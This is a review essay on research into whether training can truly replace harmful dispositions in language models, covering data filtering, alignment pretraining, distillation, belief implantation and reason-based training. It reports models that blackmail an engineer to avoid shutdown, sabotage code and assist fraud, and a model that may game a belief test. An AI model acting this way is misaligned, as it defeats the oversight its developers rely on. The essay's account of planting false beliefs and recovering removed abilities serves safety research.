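In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) argues that safety measures can affect language models in the way treatment affects some offenders, who gain insight but do not change their behaviour. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who has treated perpetrators of sexual violence for more than twenty years. Some of these offenders learn to name their distorted beliefs, write thoughtfully about their victims and make plans to avoid reoffending. Their risk scores improve even though they behave as before.

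To test this, Fukui ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. In each, ten characters played by a language model lived in a residential facility where the person in charge became increasingly coercive. Some also received an instruction to refuse to take part in abuse and to protect vulnerable people. This instruction reduced a measure of collective harm in English but increased it in Japanese, although a later study with three model families found that the Japanese result depended on the model.

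The experiment is a weak test of the clinical comparison. It retrained no models, so it cannot show whether training changes a disposition or only covers it. Fukui also measured the gap between insight and conduct by counting words. A group scored higher if its characters used more protective language, more private asides and less sexual language. The score rose in 15 of the 16 languages, but a group that protected its members and refused to join in the abuse could also score highly. The characters acted only through what they wrote, so the study had no separate record of behaviour to compare with their words.

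The two smaller GPT-4.1 models fit the comparison better, because their descriptions of themselves improved more than their answers did. But an offender may express remorse because it could help him get out of prison, whereas nobody rewarded these models for rating themselves as harmless. Retraining on correct trivia may have changed their short answers about themselves more easily than their responses to provocative requests.

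## Training meant to replace a disposition

Some researchers try to change more than a model's answers. They work on the text the model learns from, the network that holds its abilities, the facts it treats as true, or the reasons it gives for acting.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One way to stop a model from going back to something is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing text about biology that might help someone make a weapon. They took a list of key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more of those terms, a little over 8 percent of the pretraining collection. The filtered models kept their general knowledge but did no better than chance on one version of a test of dangerous biology.

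The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of specialist text. A few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo protections that developers add after pretraining. One such protection, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal state when a dangerous subject comes up. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

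O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could easily run thousands more. They think attackers would have more trouble finding good training text. Giving the model the facts directly is easier, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

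A filtered model resembles someone who never joined a movement, rather than someone who left one. It has no old disposition to replace, so its resistance cannot show that replacement is possible. It can serve as the newcomer in the comparison between *n* and *m*, because it shows how much training a model needs to learn something for the first time. But some of its slowness comes from never having seen the filtered material.

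Filtering also seems to work less well on dispositions than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones, and examples of bad behaviour in a prompt could still make them misbehave. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in few documents. Being abusive, or willing to help with anything, requires no precise knowledge.

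Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

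The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A model may therefore be able to refuse questions about a subject while knowing less about it than one might expect, although medical questions are probably easier to recognise than extremist arguments. *DETER* (2026) tests using the unwanted text, instead of discarding it, for periodic updates during pretraining that are meant to make the subject harder to learn later.

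### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add text that shows the behaviour they want. *Alignment Pretraining* used language models to write millions of articles, textbook chapters and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses well in one set of texts and badly in the other. One set or the other made up about 1 percent of the pretraining text for models with 6.9 billion weights.

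They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 imagined situations. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own. The documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect carried over to kinds of situations the documents hadn't covered.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
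|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AI behaving well helped far more than removing discussion of AI. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, while the filtered training data contains very little about such choices.

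All the models then went through the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read the good documents. The bad documents had no lasting harmful effect when the researchers spread them throughout pretraining. After the later training, the model that had read them chose badly less often than the ordinary model.

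The good documents worked almost as well when added after pretraining. In one version, the researchers trained a fully pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them from the good documents. After the usual later training, it chose badly 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model trained on such documents throughout. This is closer to what happens when someone leaves a movement, because the model already tended to choose badly. But the researchers did not test how easily that tendency would come back.

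The method failed one important test, because fine-tuning on risky advice still produced emergent misalignment in models trained on the good documents. Perhaps the documents made a model less likely to act as a bad AI without removing its ability to do so. O'Brien, who worked on both this study and the filtering one, has written in online comments that a follow-up method has had modestly positive results but is not ready for real products. The main test also required models only to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

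### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

A different method starts with a model that has an unwanted ability and copies only its good behaviour into a new network. It uses distillation, in which a "student" network learns to give the same probabilities as a "teacher". Developers already use distillation to make cheaper versions of large models. The training lowers the average, over the tokens the teacher might produce, of

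log(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. The average is zero when the two networks agree exactly.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing that training a model to match another's behaviour is not enough to remove what it has learned. They trained one small network on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only one until the two gave nearly the same probabilities for text in both languages. From its output, the bilingual network appeared to have forgotten Korean.

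When the researchers trained both networks on Korean, the one that had once known it learned much faster than its English-only teacher. A third network, which had started from random weights and copied the same teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The researchers found the same pattern with networks that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

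This is very close to the comparison between *n* and *m*, because all three networks behaved alike at the start. For the network that had once learned Korean, *n* was clearly smaller than *m*, while the two were about equal for the fresh copy. But the researchers had got rid of the old ability by discarding the network that had it, and the fresh copy had not forgotten anything, since it had never learned Korean.

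Developers usually don't have a teacher model that never learned the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore tried suppressing the ability in the existing model, for example by training it to guess at random on Korean text, and then distilling that model into a fresh network. The student resisted relearning the ability much better than its teacher did. The benefit was smaller in one case where the suppression had worked poorly.

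Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They changed each weight to

(1 − α) × old weight + α × β × *N*,

where *N* is a random number, α sets how much of the old weight to remove and β sets the amount of noise. If α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and *N* is 0.2, for example, an old weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 + 0.012, or 0.212. The suppressed model then serves as the teacher while the damaged network recovers its good behaviour. More damage removes more of the hidden ability but requires a longer repair.

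At its strongest, this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent of the computing power that retraining would take and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. For a leading model, that much computing would still be most of the cost of pretraining it again.

The results were less impressive when the researchers tried a more realistic problem, removing dangerous knowledge from Gemma 2, a Google model with about two billion weights. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88 percent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

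These experiments removed abilities, and a disposition might be harder to remove. A student that learns to predict novels as well as its teacher has to learn how villains talk. If emergent misalignment comes from a villainous character that a model can already play, as the experiments on GPT-4o suggest, distillation on general text might teach the student that character again. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

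### Changing what a model treats as true

If bad conduct depends on a false belief, correcting the belief might change the conduct. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply researchers can change what a model treats as true. They tried three methods on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using 24 false claims that ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity.

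The simplest method was a persuasive prompt. The second was to edit the weights directly so that the model linked a subject to a new fact. For the third, synthetic-document training, a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that described a world where the claim was true. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

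Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test to measure how deeply a model believed false claims it had been trained on. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, they set tasks that depended on the temperature without asking about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and asked what it really believed, or had a second model argue with it. To test internal representation, they trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones, then checked how it classified the false claim.

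| Method | Used the claim in related tasks | Kept it when challenged | Probe classified it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often gave it up | Usually |
| Direct edit of the weights | Rarely | No | No |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Only training on synthetic documents usually passed all three kinds of test. Giving models trained this way more time to think made little difference. One model recalled that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F, so it had retained the old fact but was not disposed to act on it.

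Absurd claims were less firmly implanted. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The researchers also trained a stricter probe to detect implanted falsehoods, and it missed only the most plausible ones. They point out that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. For example, the probe may have picked up on the unusually large number of words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

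Implanting beliefs can also fail when the documents do not describe a consistent world. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote specialist biology texts with false information and added them to their training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on such texts often improved their scores on the test of dangerous biology knowledge. The researchers suspect this happened because they altered each document separately, and so never taught the models a coherent set of false beliefs.

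In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special part of its prompt (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*). They trained a Qwen model with eight billion weights on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by a statement of its claim. On simple questions about new claims, the model treated the claim as its own knowledge 9 percent of the time before this training, 65 percent after training on 100 claims, and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The belief was still weaker under challenge than in models trained on one claim each.

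Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of hidden disbelief. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state partway through its layers into the words that state makes more likely. When the original model read a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared often. In the newly trained model, they appeared no more often for a false claim than for a true one.

The researchers then rewarded the model for using the claims without mentioning that they came from the prompt. Its belief scores rose but became harder to trust, because the model might have learned to pass the test without believing the claims more deeply. Officials face much the same problem with a prisoner whose release depends on renouncing his beliefs.

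These methods have mostly changed models' beliefs about isolated facts. Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test beliefs about what is right, or large systems of connected beliefs, and an ideology contains both. Their tests also measure how firmly a model holds a new belief, which does not show how easily the old one could return.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic researchers have tried to teach Claude, the company's language model, why some conduct is better. They tested it as an agent in scenarios where it could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests.

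They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations. This only reduced the rate to 15 percent. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With almost three times as much of this training text, it fell to about 1 percent.

A much smaller training set of a different kind worked just as well. It contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice, while the largest set of examples resembling the test contained 85 million. The conversations were all ordinary chat, but the test required the model to act on its own with tools, and earlier safety training had often failed to carry over from chat to such tasks. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step in which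 Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants it to have, the rate was 19 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues also combined this approach with synthetic documents. They trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether the improvement would survive pressure towards harmful behaviour.

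Other results suggest that the change was incomplete. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. They had apparently learned what Claude is supposed to value without fully adopting those values. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on the name.

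It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea with a trivial habit. They trained a small model on maths problems with boxed final answers, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to other questions.

| What the training examples contained | Answers boxed outside maths |
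|---|---:|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers and "I always put my final answer in a box" | 94.5% |
| Boxed answers and a neutral sentence about the set of problems | 62.5% |

The sentence about boxes states a rule without giving a reason for it, so it is a weak imitation of ethical reasoning. The neutral sentence did not mention boxes but still produced much of the effect, and the researchers do not know why. They also trained models to show concern for animals. Explanations that appealed to the animals' welfare had a stronger effect than ordinary practical reasons for the same advice. This supports the idea that reasons matter, but the box experiment suggests that some of the benefit may come from something else in the text.

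### Whether values have to come first

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that training values into a model after pretraining is too late, because the model has already absorbed most of its patterns of reasoning and the added values are superficial and removable. They propose building values into the training text from the first token, so that the model learns them together with its knowledge. They would rewrite the text as the experiences of one first-person narrator, who reads books, talks to teachers and relatives, and moves from simple lessons to hard moral questions. A passage on forestry might become a conversation with a kind grandfather who also teaches the child to look after the forest.

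The proposal comes with no experiments, but some evidence is consistent with it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies that found behaviours learned in pretraining harder to remove than those learned later. The experiments on elasticity by Ji and colleagues also fit the proposal. However, starting early would require developers to choose the values before training began, and would make the model harder to adapt to other purposes. Aydin and colleagues accept that early training might be only one of several layers of protection.

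The results from *Alignment Pretraining* weaken the claim that values have to come first, since good documents worked almost as well at the end of pretraining as throughout it. The content of the training data may therefore matter more than its exact timing. O'Brien also observes that the last part of pretraining now often includes material much like the examples developers use in fine-tuning, which makes the line between early and late training less clear.

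Developers could also reply that later training can be useful without erasing a disposition. If a company keeps its model's weights private and controls any further training, outsiders cannot retrain the model on thousands of bad examples. The company mainly needs good behaviour in situations it did not foresee, and Kutasov and colleagues achieved some of that with a few million tokens of advice. Ordinary fine-tuning can quickly repair emergent misalignment, which also supports this view.

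This reply depends on testing the model in enough different situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model Anthropic trained with the newer methods. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

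The reply is weaker when other people can retrain the model, even if they mean no harm. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that had learned to accept impermanence, which made it less likely to do harm to protect itself. Further fine-tuning on harmless material could erase this improvement while leaving the model's abilities intact. It held up better if the model had first trained on synthetic documents about the values, or if the original fine-tuning had included some of the model's own ordinary answers. A company that adapts such a model for customer service could therefore undo its safety training without noticing, because the model would still do its job well.
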